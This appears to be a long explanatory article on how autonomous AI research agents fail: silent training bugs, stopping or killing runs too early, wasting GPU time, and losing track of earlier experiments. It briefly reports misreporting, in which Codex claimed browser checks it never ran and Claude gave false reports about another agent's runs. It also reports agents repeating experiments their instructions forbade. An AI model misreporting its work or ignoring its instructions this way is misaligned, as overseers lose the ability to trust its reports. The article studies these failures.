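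Some agents do notice when a file changes without their editing it. In one trace that Prime Intellect published, a model found that its code had changed unexpectedly and suspected that one of its subagents (helper agents it had started) had edited the shared folder. It later told its subagents to analyse without editing anything.

### How a bug turns a good idea into a failure

A silent bug wastes the run and can also lead the agent to abandon a good idea. The log gets an ordinary entry with the idea, its loss and the word "discard", so the agent has little reason to try the idea again. Running a few more seeds can show that a good idea failed by bad luck, but a bug affects every seed, so extra runs only make the agent more confident in the wrong conclusion.

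Grok 4.5 lost row normalization twice in this way because of its own scaling bugs, according to Prime Intellect. The idea was probably worth having, since a version of Muon with row normalization gave Claude a modest gain in the May experiment, and a closely related method was part of both agents' best recipes in the following round. Grok 4.5's best result was 3,120 steps, while the leading model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726. The two models differed in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the bugs hurt Grok 4.5's result.

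Kimi K3 handled a similar problem better. It had written its own version of SOAP, an optimizer that tracks gradients in a rotated coordinate system and updates the rotation every few steps. The test run ended at a loss of 4.79, while the Muon recipe reached about 3.31. K3 treated the gap as a possible sign of a bug and tested its optimizer on a tiny problem with a known answer. After 400 steps, plain gradient descent had removed more than 99 percent of the error, while K3's SOAP had removed only 21 percent. SOAP's updates were almost at right angles to the gradient, so each step barely reduced the error.

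The cause was a mathematical error. SOAP keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares, and K3's code rotated both in the same way. But rotating the squares doesn't give the squares of the rotated gradients. If a gradient of (3, 4) turns by 45 degrees, it becomes (4.95, 0.71), whose squares are 24.5 and 0.5. Rotating the original squares, 9 and 16, gives 17.7 and 4.95. K3 changed the code to rebuild the squares after each rotation, and the loss fell to 3.57.

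K3 still rejected SOAP because 3.57 was well short of Muon's result. The rejection may have been too hasty, since SOAP can help in a different recipe. Claude's record of 2,930 steps in May used it for some of the weights.

### A benchmark for runs that train but don't learn

To measure how often agents let a silent failure through, researchers need tasks where they know what a correct run achieves. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (Ding and Zhan, 2026) builds such tasks around fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a customer's purpose. A run "trains but doesn't learn" if training looks healthy, meaning it finishes with a finite loss and gradients within bounds, but the resulting model is no better than the original. To count as learning, the model must beat the original on unseen examples by at least 6 to 8 percentage points, depending on the task, and pass a significance test.

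An agent takes the role of an engineer who receives a customer's request. It can inspect the training data but not the test answers. The work has ten stages, and a program scores each of them from the platform's records, ignoring the agent's own account:

1. Intake: identify the task, the metric and the data format.
2. Plan: choose a training method.
3. Configuration: choose settings that suit the hardware.
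4. Schedule: fit the job into the GPU budget.
5. Training.
6. Evaluation on unseen examples.
7. Registration of the model, with its documentation.
8. Deployment, which needs a human's approval.
9. Cost review.
10. Handoff to the customer.

Ding and Zhan first broke some runs on purpose. They trained four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to sort bank customers' questions into categories, using three seeds for each model. Correct training raised accuracy from 24–33 percent to 76–80 percent. When they swapped the category labels, all 12 runs trained normally but ended below 5 percent accuracy. With random errors in the labels, 11 of 12 runs failed to learn.

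A monitor compared the training loss with the loss on 64 clean examples every ten steps. It caught 11 of the 12 runs with swapped labels, typically at step 250 of 300, and raised no false alarms in 36 correct runs. But it missed all 11 failures caused by random label errors, which only the final evaluation exposed.

The main experiment used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In 38 complete episodes on four tasks, no agent delivered a model that had failed to learn. Twelve such runs occurred on a fifth task, which Ding and Zhan excluded because even the correct settings brought almost no improvement. In the worst of these episodes, an agent retrained the model 15 times and spent $10.98 on a model no better than the original.

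Seeing no failures in 38 episodes is encouraging, but a true failure rate of 7.6 percent would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The tasks were also forgiving. The best-known mistake in fine-tuning is to compute the loss on the customer's question as well as on the answer. With 200 tokens of question and 3 of answer, 98.5 percent of the loss then comes from text the model doesn't need to produce. Runs with this mistake still cleared the required margin at every training length Ding and Zhan tried.

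An earlier test shows that agents make the mistake when a request is vague. Ding and Zhan designed a task so that the mistake would ruin the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini made the mistake on all five seeds, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made it on two. Human engineers made it once in five.

Two engineers with more than a year's experience, each working with a coding assistant, failed 6 and 9 percent of the stages that called for judgment. The agents in the main experiment failed 10 percent (Gemini), 25 percent (DeepSeek), 35 percent (Opus) and 40 percent (GPT-5.6-luna). The comparison is rough, because the engineers worked on an older set of tasks with five judgment stages instead of four, and one annotator supplied all the reference answers.

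Many of the agents' failures had little to do with training. The platform rejected 31 of the 38 successful models, mostly over badly formatted documentation or cost reports. When Ding and Zhan gave the agents the correct training settings, the platform still rejected 22 of 24.

These agents didn't write the training code, which is the biggest limitation in applying the findings to agents that edit training scripts. They chose a plan and the platform carried it out faithfully, so they could misread the data but couldn't introduce a scaling bug like Grok's.

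### Checks for silent bugs, and what they miss

Several quick checks catch silent bugs before a long run. The oldest is to look at the loss before training starts. An untrained network should give every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens the loss should be near ln(50,304), or 10.8. A much higher loss usually means that the last layer's starting weights are too large. This check can't detect optimizer bugs, because no update has happened yet. It also misses scrambled labels, because an untrained network does equally badly on any labels.

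Another check in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* is to train on one small batch until the network has memorized it. If the loss won't fall to near zero, something is broken. A third check is to copy the weights, take a training step and confirm that the weights differ from the copy.

Gwardys measured how well such checks work by planting 17 types of silent bug in 103 working models. His own library, torchtest2, runs up to 18 checks on a single batch, in about a second for a typical model. These are the percentages of planted bugs that each method caught, leaving out alarms that it also raised on the intact model:

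| Planted bug | Overfit one batch | Check that weights move | torchtest2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of zero | 89 | 82 | 96 |
| Last layer missing from the optimizer | 5 | 82 | 96 |
| Layer never used | 0 | 82 | 96 |
| Examples in a batch mixed together | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Attention mask ignored | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| All 17 types | 24 | 44 | 78 |

Overfitting one batch does poorly as a test for bugs because a network can memorize a few examples even when part of it is missing. But Gwardys required the loss to fall by only 10 percent, and Karpathy's stricter version might catch more.

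The check on moving weights raised a false alarm on 18 percent of the intact models. Some weights properly stand still at first. If a gate starts at zero, the branch behind it gets no gradient until the gate has moved, so the check should cover several steps. Movement doesn't prove learning either, because weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, can move them without any gradient. It is more reliable to compare the model's list of weights with the optimizer's:

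```python
owned = {id(p) for g in optimizer.param_groups for p in g["params"]}
missing = [name for name, p in model.named_parameters()
           if p.requires_grad and id(p) not in owned]
assert not missing, missing
```

A script with several optimizers has to combine their lists first.

Agents also need to confirm that their edits reached the file. Python's `replace` function returns the text unchanged, without an error, when it can't find the passage to replace. In the runs that Prime Intellect published, Kimi K3 guarded against this by asserting before each edit that the old text occurred exactly once. The assertion also catches text that occurs more than once, where the edit would change a place the agent hadn't considered. It can't detect a later line that overrides the new value, or a linter that changes it afterwards.

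When an agent rebuilds a published method, it can check its work by comparing its score with the published one. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, describes an agent whose baseline reached 54.21 percent where the paper had 61.4. The agent had both numbers but kept building on its own version. Even a matching score doesn't prove the work is correct. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), an agent reproduced a reported figure almost exactly but used the wrong subset of the data.

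All these checks together still miss most reported silent bugs. Gwardys reviewed 28 PyTorch problems from Stack Overflow. Nine were silent bugs, and a tool that inspects only the model and one batch could detect just three of them. Such a tool could also detect only three of the 18 silent training errors in a second collection. The rest were in the data loading, the training loop, the communication between GPUs or the libraries. Watching the loss curve doesn't reliably catch these bugs either, because *TTrace* (2025), a paper on multi-GPU training, found that runs with silent bugs can have loss and gradient curves much like those of correct runs.

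No general check can catch every silent bug, because whether a result is correct depends on what the code was supposed to do. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) concludes that each use needs its own test. An agent is in a good position to write that test because it knows the purpose of its edit. For example, before adding a gate that starts at zero, it can predict that the gate will be nonzero after 100 steps. If it plans to shrink a batch, it can first add an assertion that each update still covers 65,536 tokens.

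The harness should run these tests and keep the output, because an agent's own report is not enough evidence. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 255 bug reports in which an agent's software mishandled something the model did, and 108 of them involved silent errors. In one, Codex claimed to have run a series of checks in a web browser, but it had no access to the tools it named, and the log contained no trace of the checks.

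## Why do agents stop too soon?

An agent that writes correct code and reads its results correctly can still fail by stopping too soon. It may end its session with hours of budget left, kill a training run before the loss is informative, or drop an idea after a test too weak to judge it. A harness can restart an agent that ended its session, but restarting doesn't recover a run the agent killed or an idea it wrongly rejected.

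### Killing a run before the learning rate comes down

An unfinished run is easy to misjudge, because much of the improvement in loss comes late, as the learning rate falls. A simplified model shows why. Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and its loss is ½*hw*², so the best value of *w* is zero. Each batch of text gives a slightly wrong gradient, *hw* plus a random error with variance σ². With a learning rate of η, each step is

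*w* ← *w* − η(*hw* + error).

The gradient pulls *w* towards zero, and the errors keep knocking it away. After many steps the two effects balance, and the average loss settles at

ησ² / (2(2 − η*h*)), or about ησ²/4 when η is small.

This leftover loss is roughly proportional to the learning rate. More training at the same rate doesn't remove it, but lowering the rate does.

A recipe with a high learning rate can therefore have a worse loss halfway through training and a better one at the end. Suppose recipe A has a loss of 3.50 at the midpoint and recipe B, with a higher rate, has 3.53. If random errors account for 0.10 of A's loss and 0.15 of B's, then without them B is ahead, by 3.38 to 3.40. An agent that compares the midpoint losses would stop B, the better recipe.

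In its speedrun experiment of May 2026, Prime Intellect saw Codex kill runs before the learning rate had finished decaying. It published an example but no count, so it's unclear how many good recipes Codex rejected this way. A fairer short test gives every recipe a complete schedule, for instance 1,000 steps with the learning rate reaching zero at the last one. The best settings for a short run can still differ from those for a long one, but the agent would at least be comparing finished runs.

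Agents also kill runs just because they are slow. In *InnovatorBench*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested four models on language-model research tasks and describe a case of what they call impatience. One agent had a training run that needed about ten hours. Although it had 21 hours left, the agent wrote that it had "limited time", killed the run and looked for something that would train faster, which led to a worse result.

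In another case, an agent took empty logs as a sign of failure. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 a tool for running jobs in parallel. It started three reinforcement-learning jobs, found their logs empty, concluded that they had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Its final score was zero on all eleven seeds. An empty log is weak evidence of failure, because when Python prints to a file, it often holds the text in memory and writes it in large blocks.

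Waiting longer wouldn't always have helped. On the same task, another of their agents sent more than 55 messages checking on a stalled job without noticing that the last line of the log never changed. Both agents needed a better way to tell whether the job was still working, such as checking its processor use or the time of its last saved checkpoint.

### Ending the session

Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, was idle for about 22 hours of its first session in Prime Intellect's experiment because it had stopped on its own. Its instructions were to keep going and, when it reached a conclusion, to start a subagent to research new directions, but it kept asking the user for direction instead.

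About 43 hours into the logged run, three variations of the learning-rate schedule failed. Claude then wrote "SESSION FINAL" and didn't schedule its next wake-up. Within minutes it resumed, citing the user's instructions. Over the next hour and a half it declared the loop finished three more times and restarted each time within five minutes. At hour 47 it stopped again, saying it had run out of options, and did nothing for two and a half hours until a human told it to continue.

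Plenty of improvement was still possible. Claude's best result before the two agents exchanged notes was 3,100 steps, and its later sessions lowered that to 3,040 and then 2,930. But much of that progress came from outside ideas. After a restart, Claude looked again at the contest's public contributions and found Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that became part of its record recipe. When Prime Intellect required the agents to come up with original ideas, neither improved on the baseline. So Claude may have been nearly right that it had run out of ideas of its own, but it was wrong to stop without checking the public contributions, which would have taken minutes.

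A few failures in a row are also weak evidence that no improvements are left. In the two-day autoresearch session that Fortune reported, only one experiment in 35 brought an improvement. At that rate, the chance that 50 experiments in a row fail is (34/35)^50, or about 23 percent. Improvements get rarer as a script gets better, so long streaks of failures become even more likely while some improvements remain.

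Codex, running GPT-5.5, was almost never idle. It kept its job queue full and continued working through every context compaction. But it could spend hours sweeping the same few settings. It first tested MuonEq about 74 hours after it first tested NorMuon, although the two are nearly the same idea. Both normalize Muon's update, NorMuon after Muon's main step and MuonEq before it.

Despite its 22 idle hours, Claude was well ahead when the agents exchanged notes, with 3,100 steps to Codex's 3,296 (fewer is better). In the last session the gap was small, 2,930 to 2,950. This shows that hours of activity are a poor measure of research, but it doesn't establish that idling is harmless, because the models differed, they drew on different sources, and Claude had written most of the instructions that both followed.

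When Prime Intellect asked Claude to write about its idle time, Claude argued that it hadn't wasted any computing, since the GPUs weren't running while it waited. That is a fair defence if someone else can use the GPUs in the meantime, but this experiment was meant to use machines that would otherwise have stood idle.

Agents have been stopping too soon for a while. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) gave six models up to 12 hours to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. All except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, saying either that the work was complete or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. In *RECLAIM*, failed runs used only 29 percent of their budget on average.

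Starace and colleagues then removed the option to finish early and told the models to work in small steps. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2 to 24.4 percent and o3-mini's from 2.6 to 8.5, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0 to 16.1. Since the prompts changed along with the stopping rule, it's unclear which change affected the scores. Tripling o1's time to 36 hours raised its score only to 26.0 percent.

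### Dropping an idea after a weak test

An idea that an agent abandons too early is harder to spot than an idle session, because the log shows an experiment with a negative result. The most detailed evidence comes from the CRUX project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two papers that were not yet public and had the papers' authors grade the answers. The questions were about controlling the personas that language models adopt and detecting when a table of data has drifted from a model's training data.

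Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, including a 24-hour extension, $3,000 of API credit and a separate GPU allowance. The authors clearly rejected both papers. The persona agent had spent just over a third of its API credit, and the other agent about 40 percent.

In pilot runs, agents settled on an approach too quickly. Kirgis and colleagues therefore barred the agents from writing during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough, but this didn't help. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration across three methods, tried the first, got some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, which one of the original authors called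 "a huge leap".

Small experiments make this mistake likely. Suppose two of six ideas are sound, and each test has a 30 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The agent then rejects both sound ideas 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time. A test on a single seed can also easily miss a real effect. The agents in the study began with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection moved them towards a less interesting one.

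The agents' own reviewer, a subagent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have started a subagent with a clean history to try something different, but rarely did. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. The task may have encouraged this, since it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had no answer.

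Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, this time with a harness that made the agent continue whenever it stopped with time and money left. This fixed the early stopping, and the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. The agent spent most of it trying out different hypotheses and had little left when it began to test one on a larger scale, so the experiments were again too small.

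Three main runs on two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. None of this affects the dates and spending in the logs, which are the evidence that the agents stopped early. Garikaparthi and colleagues also found narrow searching in more than 20 runs on one task, where the agent proposed a variation of the same method every time.

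### Finishing runs that no longer matter

An agent that never stops anything early can waste just as much. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of nine optimizers to adopt. An optimizer qualified if training took at most 25 percent longer than the baseline and the loss at step 1,000 was at least 0.005 lower. Within half an hour of training, the results ruled out eight of the nine, but Opus ran all 50 available training runs to the end.

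The agent got the right answer, but it took 19.0 hours, compared with 4.0 hours for a careful schedule. The four GPUs were busy 93 percent of the time, so checking utilization would have revealed little wrong. The GPU time cost about $520 and the agent's tokens about $2.

Stopping the eight losing runs would not have repeated Codex's mistake. An agent that stops a run at the midpoint is guessing what the final loss will be. The rule here depended on facts that further training couldn't change. For example, if every step takes 40 percent longer than the baseline's, the optimizer fails on speed however good its final loss is.

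Pakhomov and colleagues built a simulated GPU to study this cheaply. The agent's script starts normally, but a modified version of PyTorch detects the GPU work and replays a recorded run instead. An eight-hour job still takes eight hours and returns the losses from the original run. The right answer is therefore known in advance, and agents differ mainly in how long they take to reach it. But an agent can launch only experiments that someone has already run.

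Eight models, working without help, used 52 percent of their GPU time for work the answer needed and 22 percent for work it didn't need. The GPUs were idle for the other 26 percent. These figures don't show how common waste is, because Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which waste had persisted in earlier tests, nine in all.

Much of the idle time came from starting a long job late. One task required 40 evaluations, one of which took 8.1 hours. That evaluation was 36th on the list, and agents tended to go down the list in order. An agent that starts it first can finish everything on four GPUs in about 9.1 hours. Starting it four hours in raises the total to at least 12.1 hours, and the other GPUs run out of work before the end.

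Two simple remedies failed. One was a sentence telling the agent to keep every GPU busy until all the runs had finished. The other was a scheduler that started waiting jobs as soon as a GPU was free. With Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, GPU time changed as follows:

| Share of GPU time | No help | Sentence | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle although a job was ready | 5.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Idle with no job to start | 22.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
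| Busy with unneeded work | 21.3% | 26.3% | 24.6% |

Both remedies filled gaps between jobs, but neither changed which jobs the agents ran or in what order. On the task with nine optimizers, the remedies even encouraged the agents to launch nearly everything available.

The remedy that worked divided the task between the agent and a program. Before anything runs, the agent writes a plan that quotes the rule for the decision, lists every job the rule could need, and estimates how long each job will take. For each candidate, the plan marks as checks the results that could rule it out with the least compute. The program then starts the jobs, runs the rest of a candidate's jobs only after its checks have passed, and calls the agent when a result needs judging.

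In one task, a method for saving memory qualified only if it scored within 2 points of the uncompressed model on every test. After 30 minutes, the program reported that one method had scored 59.96, which was 2.46 points below the uncompressed model's 62.42. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rejected the method seven seconds later. The program then stopped one of the method's evaluations and cancelled two more, including one that would have taken 8.1 hours. The agent reached its answer in 4.5 hours, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 had taken 9.7 hours without the plan and the program.

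Across five models, the system removed 82 percent of the extra time beyond a careful schedule. It removed about 90 percent for the three Claude models, 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 48 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. Pakhomov and colleagues tuned the system on the same nine tasks, so these results probably overstate how well it works. It also needs a list of jobs in advance. Nobody has tested it on work like a speedrun, where the agent comes up with each experiment after seeing the result of the last one.

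### Why agents give up

Some of the idle sessions are due to harness defaults. A coding assistant normally ends its turn when the model sends a message without using a tool, because a human usually reads the message and replies. In an unattended session nobody replies, so the agent sits idle. Claude's log is consistent with this. Its loop continued only if Claude scheduled another wake-up, so the session ended whenever Claude didn't schedule one.

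But models behave very differently in the same harness. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did every task three times, with the longest requested time typically 16 times the shortest.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Increase in working time for a request 16 times as long |
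|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 12.1 times |

On the longest request for each task, Fable stopped early 89 percent of the time, typically after 30 percent of the requested time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also swapped the harnesses for 34 of the tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. The difference between Fable and Astra was about the same in either harness, and more than four times as large as the effect of switching harnesses. Harness defaults might matter more in sessions that last for days, which the swap didn't cover.

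Agents may also stop too soon because they misjudge how long their work takes. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models to estimate how long short tasks would take them. GPT-5's typical estimate was six times too long, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times too long. A model that estimates its work at human speed may treat a deadline as close when there is time for dozens more experiments. Kirgis and colleagues explain their agents' unused budgets this way.

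Giving agents a clock doesn't seem to be enough to keep them from stopping too soon. The CRUX agents could check their remaining time and money, and often did. The InnovatorBench agent knew it had 21 hours and still thought its time was limited. Agents also need to know how much work fits into the time they have. Astra keeps time well, but its forecasts of how long a task will take are typically wrong by a factor of 2.9.

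Training on short tasks could explain both problems. A model that has learned mostly from coding tasks that end when the tests pass has had little practice at using the hours after a first success. Fable's behaviour fits this, since it mostly works for as long as the task seems to need. Asking it to work longer had much more effect on open-ended tasks, where there is always more to improve. On one of these, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes. This evidence is indirect, because the companies don't publish what tasks they train on.

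None of these explanations accounts well for why agents drop ideas while they are still working. In the repeat of the CRUX study, the agent ran tests that were too small even though a harness kept it going. A more likely explanation is that agents judge evidence poorly, which a longer session doesn't correct.

### When it is right to stop

Stopping with budget left is often sensible. In the *AgentTime* experiment, the longest and shortest time requests gave the same score on nearly two thirds of tasks. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent sat idle after apparently finishing. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, which the agent spent mostly on retries without improving its results.

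Starting again can also work better than continuing. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous ML Engineering?* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) varied the time limit for a single attempt. Agents did better with longer limits, though even when told to use up to 12 hours they used far less. But when the researchers took the best of several attempts that fit into six hours, raising the limit above three hours helped little. A fresh attempt may avoid an early mistake that a longer attempt would keep building on.

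The right time to stop depends on the task. If a rule settles the question, the agent should stop as soon as the rule yields an answer. A speedrun has no such stopping point, and another experiment takes little away from other work if the machines would otherwise be idle, so the agent should continue until its budget runs out. If it has no ideas, it can read new work, test whether each part of its recipe still helps, or retry an idea that it rejected on weak evidence.

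When the answer depends on noisy results, the agent has to decide in advance when to check them. One of the *ComputeWise* tasks allowed 49 training runs for comparing three optimizers. The careful schedule set three points for a statistical test, and the second test, after 24 runs, gave the answer. Only 27 of 48 plans by Claude models included such points, and most of the others resulted in all 49 runs being used.

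Looking more often without a plan makes false positives more likely. With one test at the usual 5 percent level, two equally good recipes will appear to differ one time in 20. If the agent tests at three evenly spaced points and stops at the first positive result, that chance rises to about 11 percent. The agent therefore needs a threshold stricter than 5 percent at each look, or it will too often save computing time by stopping on a lucky result.

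## Why do agents lose track of their earlier experiments?

After a few hundred runs, an agent often no longer knows what evidence led it to reject an idea, so it can't go back and retry the ideas it rejected on weak evidence. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of running Karpathy's loop on two models for Amazon's book recommendations. On one model, agents tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although it made the model overfit and their instructions told them not to test it again. On the other, they ran about five experiments with settings already recorded as failures. Each took 9 to 19 hours, for a total of 45 to 95 hours of training.

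An agent can lose track of an earlier experiment because the record is no longer in the text that the model reads, or because the agent overlooks the record or dismisses it. The Amazon agents justified repeating experiments by claiming that the context was different this time.

### What disappears when the context fills up

A language model's only memory of a session is the text it receives with each request, called its context. This includes its instructions, the files it has read, the output of its commands and its own reasoning. The context has a maximum length. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) notes that one ten-hour run of PostTrainBench can exceed it. Typically, when the context is 90 to 95 percent full, the harness prompts the model to summarize its work and deletes the history, and the model continues from the summary. Developers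 call this context compaction.

The agent has to write the summary before it knows which details it will need. *KVMem* (2026) argues formally that if two different histories produce the same summary, the agent can't use that summary to answer any question on which the histories differ. For example, the summary may contain only "0.03 was worse" whether the agent tested a learning rate of 0.03 on one seed or on five.

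Compaction affects scores less than one might expect. Salle and colleagues forced it at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At 160,000 tokens, the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which accept a million tokens, stayed about the same across these settings. The older GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from about 0.60 to 0.38 on PaperBench when compaction came early. Results on PostTrainBench, the closest of the three benchmarks to editing a training script, varied too much to support a conclusion.

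Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the files that agents leave on disk and can reread. Compaction mainly destroys information that exists only in the context. On a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted one rule on average, and the tenth omitted about two. An agent that edits a training script still has its code and table of results after compaction, but it loses its doubts about a lucky run, or its reason for dropping an idea, unless it wrote them down.

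Even when a summary keeps the facts, the agent may use them badly. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares an agent's next actions with and without compaction, drawing 24 samples for each version of the history. Recent events influenced the agent's decisions differently once they were summarized. The experiments could not fully separate cases where facts were missing from cases where the agent had the facts but used them badly.

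Rereading the whole log avoids this problem but uses many tokens. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) points out that the prompt in Karpathy's loop grows with every experiment. If each entry takes 100 tokens, the 700th experiment requires reading 70,000 tokens of history, and the whole session requires reading about 25 million.

A fixed memory limit keeps costs down but discards more of the agent's history. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) caps the agent's memory at about 5,000 characters, of which a human-written brief may take 3,000. The remaining 2,000 fit about twenty 100-character entries. The agent keeps recent decisions and its best results and drops routine entries. Old failed experiments are unlikely to be kept, so this memory does little to stop the agent from repeating them.

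### What a log entry has to hold

A good entry lets a later session understand and rerun an experiment it has no memory of. It should contain the exact version of the code, the settings, the seed, the result and the reason for keeping or rejecting the change. It should also identify the run that served as the comparison. Suppose an agent on the speedrun's optimizer track has made these three runs:

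| Run | Recipe | Steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Incumbent | 3,100 | 3.2790 |
| 13 | Incumbent, shorter training | 3,000 | 3.2825 |
| 14 | Run 13 with a higher embedding learning rate | 3,000 | 3.2805 |

Run 14 should be compared with run 13, which it beats by 0.0020. Suppose the log has no column for steps. After a compaction, the agent sees a best loss of 3.2790 and a new loss of 3.2805, concludes that the higher rate hurts, and discards it. Unless the difference between runs 13 and 14 is seed noise, the agent has rejected an improvement because it compared run 14 with the wrong run.

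Agents repeat experiments when their records leave out the settings. If an agent logs run 14 only as "higher embedding rate, discard", it can't tell in a later session whether it tried 0.4 or 0.8. It then has to run the test again or leave the whole range unexplored.

### Forgotten jobs and misreported runs

Some facts, such as which GPUs are in use, change too quickly for a log to track. In a 2025 InnovatorBench run, an agent started a job on one GPU at action 174 to generate text with a trained model. At action 229, it launched a training job that needed every GPU on the same machine. The training crashed because it requested 892 MiB of memory on a GPU with 776 MiB free. Wu and colleagues attributed the crash to fading memory and attention. Their harness summarized the older half of the context when the context was nearly full, so the summary may have omitted the first launch, but the agent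 may also have overlooked it. In either case, listing the processes on the GPUs before each launch would have revealed the conflict.

Claude's two false reports to Prime Intellect about Codex had a different cause, because the results were all on disk. In one, Claude searched for the wrong file endings, found nothing, and concluded that Codex had no multi-seed runs. In the other, the monitoring agent left out Codex's best run, which Codex had not committed. A shared table listing each run, its seed and whether the agent had committed it would have made both mistakes less likely.

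A complete log can also describe the wrong code. If a subagent edits a shared folder, as one model suspected in Prime Intellect's August experiment, the log may describe the change the agent planned while the result comes from different code. For record claims, Prime Intellect's launch script saves the exact source code with the eight losses. An agent could do the same for every run, or give each subagent its own copy of the folder.

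### Components that nobody removes

In May, Prime Intellect's agents kept adding components to their recipes and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. Codex's last recipe combined more than a dozen components and special settings. An ablation tests whether a component helps by removing it and retraining. Ablations made up about 5 percent of the roughly 10,000 runs, and Prime Intellect credits Keller Jordan with reminding the team to do them. Some components of Claude's recipe had been making it worse, and in Claude's last session a thorough round of ablations and some retuning improved the record by about 20 steps.

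A list of accepted edits can hide the fact that an edit no longer helps, because each entry shows the gain measured when the agent added it. Suppose a cap on the size of updates saves 30 steps. Later, the agent adds a normalization that saves another 25 and also keeps the updates small. The cap may now do nothing, or even hurt, but the log still lists it as saving 30 steps. The agent can check by removing each component in turn. For a recipe with 12 components, doing this on three seeds takes 36 runs, a small fraction of a session with thousands.

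The strongest models in the August experiment ran such checks repeatedly, retesting the other components whenever they merged a new one. Kimi K3 had set its previous record with two mechanisms, and it deleted both after a new normalization made them useless.

### Ten weeks with one research log

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), from University College Dublin, gives the most detailed account of an agent's log. One agent spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition network, testing about 100 ideas one at a time and using about 2,400 GPU-hours. The network could compare channels (the different features it extracts from an image) but not positions, so most standard recipes did not apply directly.

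The agent's only memory between sessions was a text file. Each entry had seven fields:

1. An identifier and a title naming the one thing that changed.
2. The reason for the test.
3. A source, or a note that the idea was the agent's own.
4. The exact change.
5. The expected size and computing cost.
6. The result, compared with the incumbent, and a short interpretation.
7. The status, with the code version if the agent kept the change.

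Safdar and Saadeldin list nine human interventions, one of which concerned memory. In the second phase, the log had outgrown what the agent could use effectively, so they began requiring the agent to read the full log at the start of every session and had it write a short document about what it had learned. They report that the document made later proposals more coherent, and that decisions got worse when they briefly dropped the template to save tokens, but they give no figures for either effect.

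The humans also intervened when the project moved to a larger network and a harder set of images. The agent had been carrying over old settings as though they were general facts, so they told it to retune its training recipe. For example, turning off mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images, together with a related method had raised accuracy by 0.68 points on the first dataset, but a mild version of mixup raised it by 0.77 points on the second. A log entry for a finding like this needs to include the conditions in which it held.

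Missing fields make parts of the published table of experiments, a shortened version of the log, hard to interpret. Early in the second phase, one design scored 84.11 percent, 2.77 points above the incumbent, but was marked "discarded" without explanation. The final design of that phase reached only 83.37 percent after 100 epochs. The discarded design may have trained for longer, since going from 100 to 300 epochs added 1.7 points to the final design. The agent also tested the same arrangement of layers twice, 17 experiments apart, and rejected it both times. The recipe had changed in between, so the agent may have repeated the test deliberately, or it may have lost track of the first one.

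The Dublin agent followed the same keep-or-revert rule as Karpathy's loop, which keeps a change only if it helps immediately. If two changes each lower accuracy by 0.1 points alone but raise it by 0.3 together, an agent that tests one change at a time will reject both. The Dublin agent never built on a rejected version. The rule also let it keep several gains of 0.01 points, which is one more correct image in a test set of 10,000.

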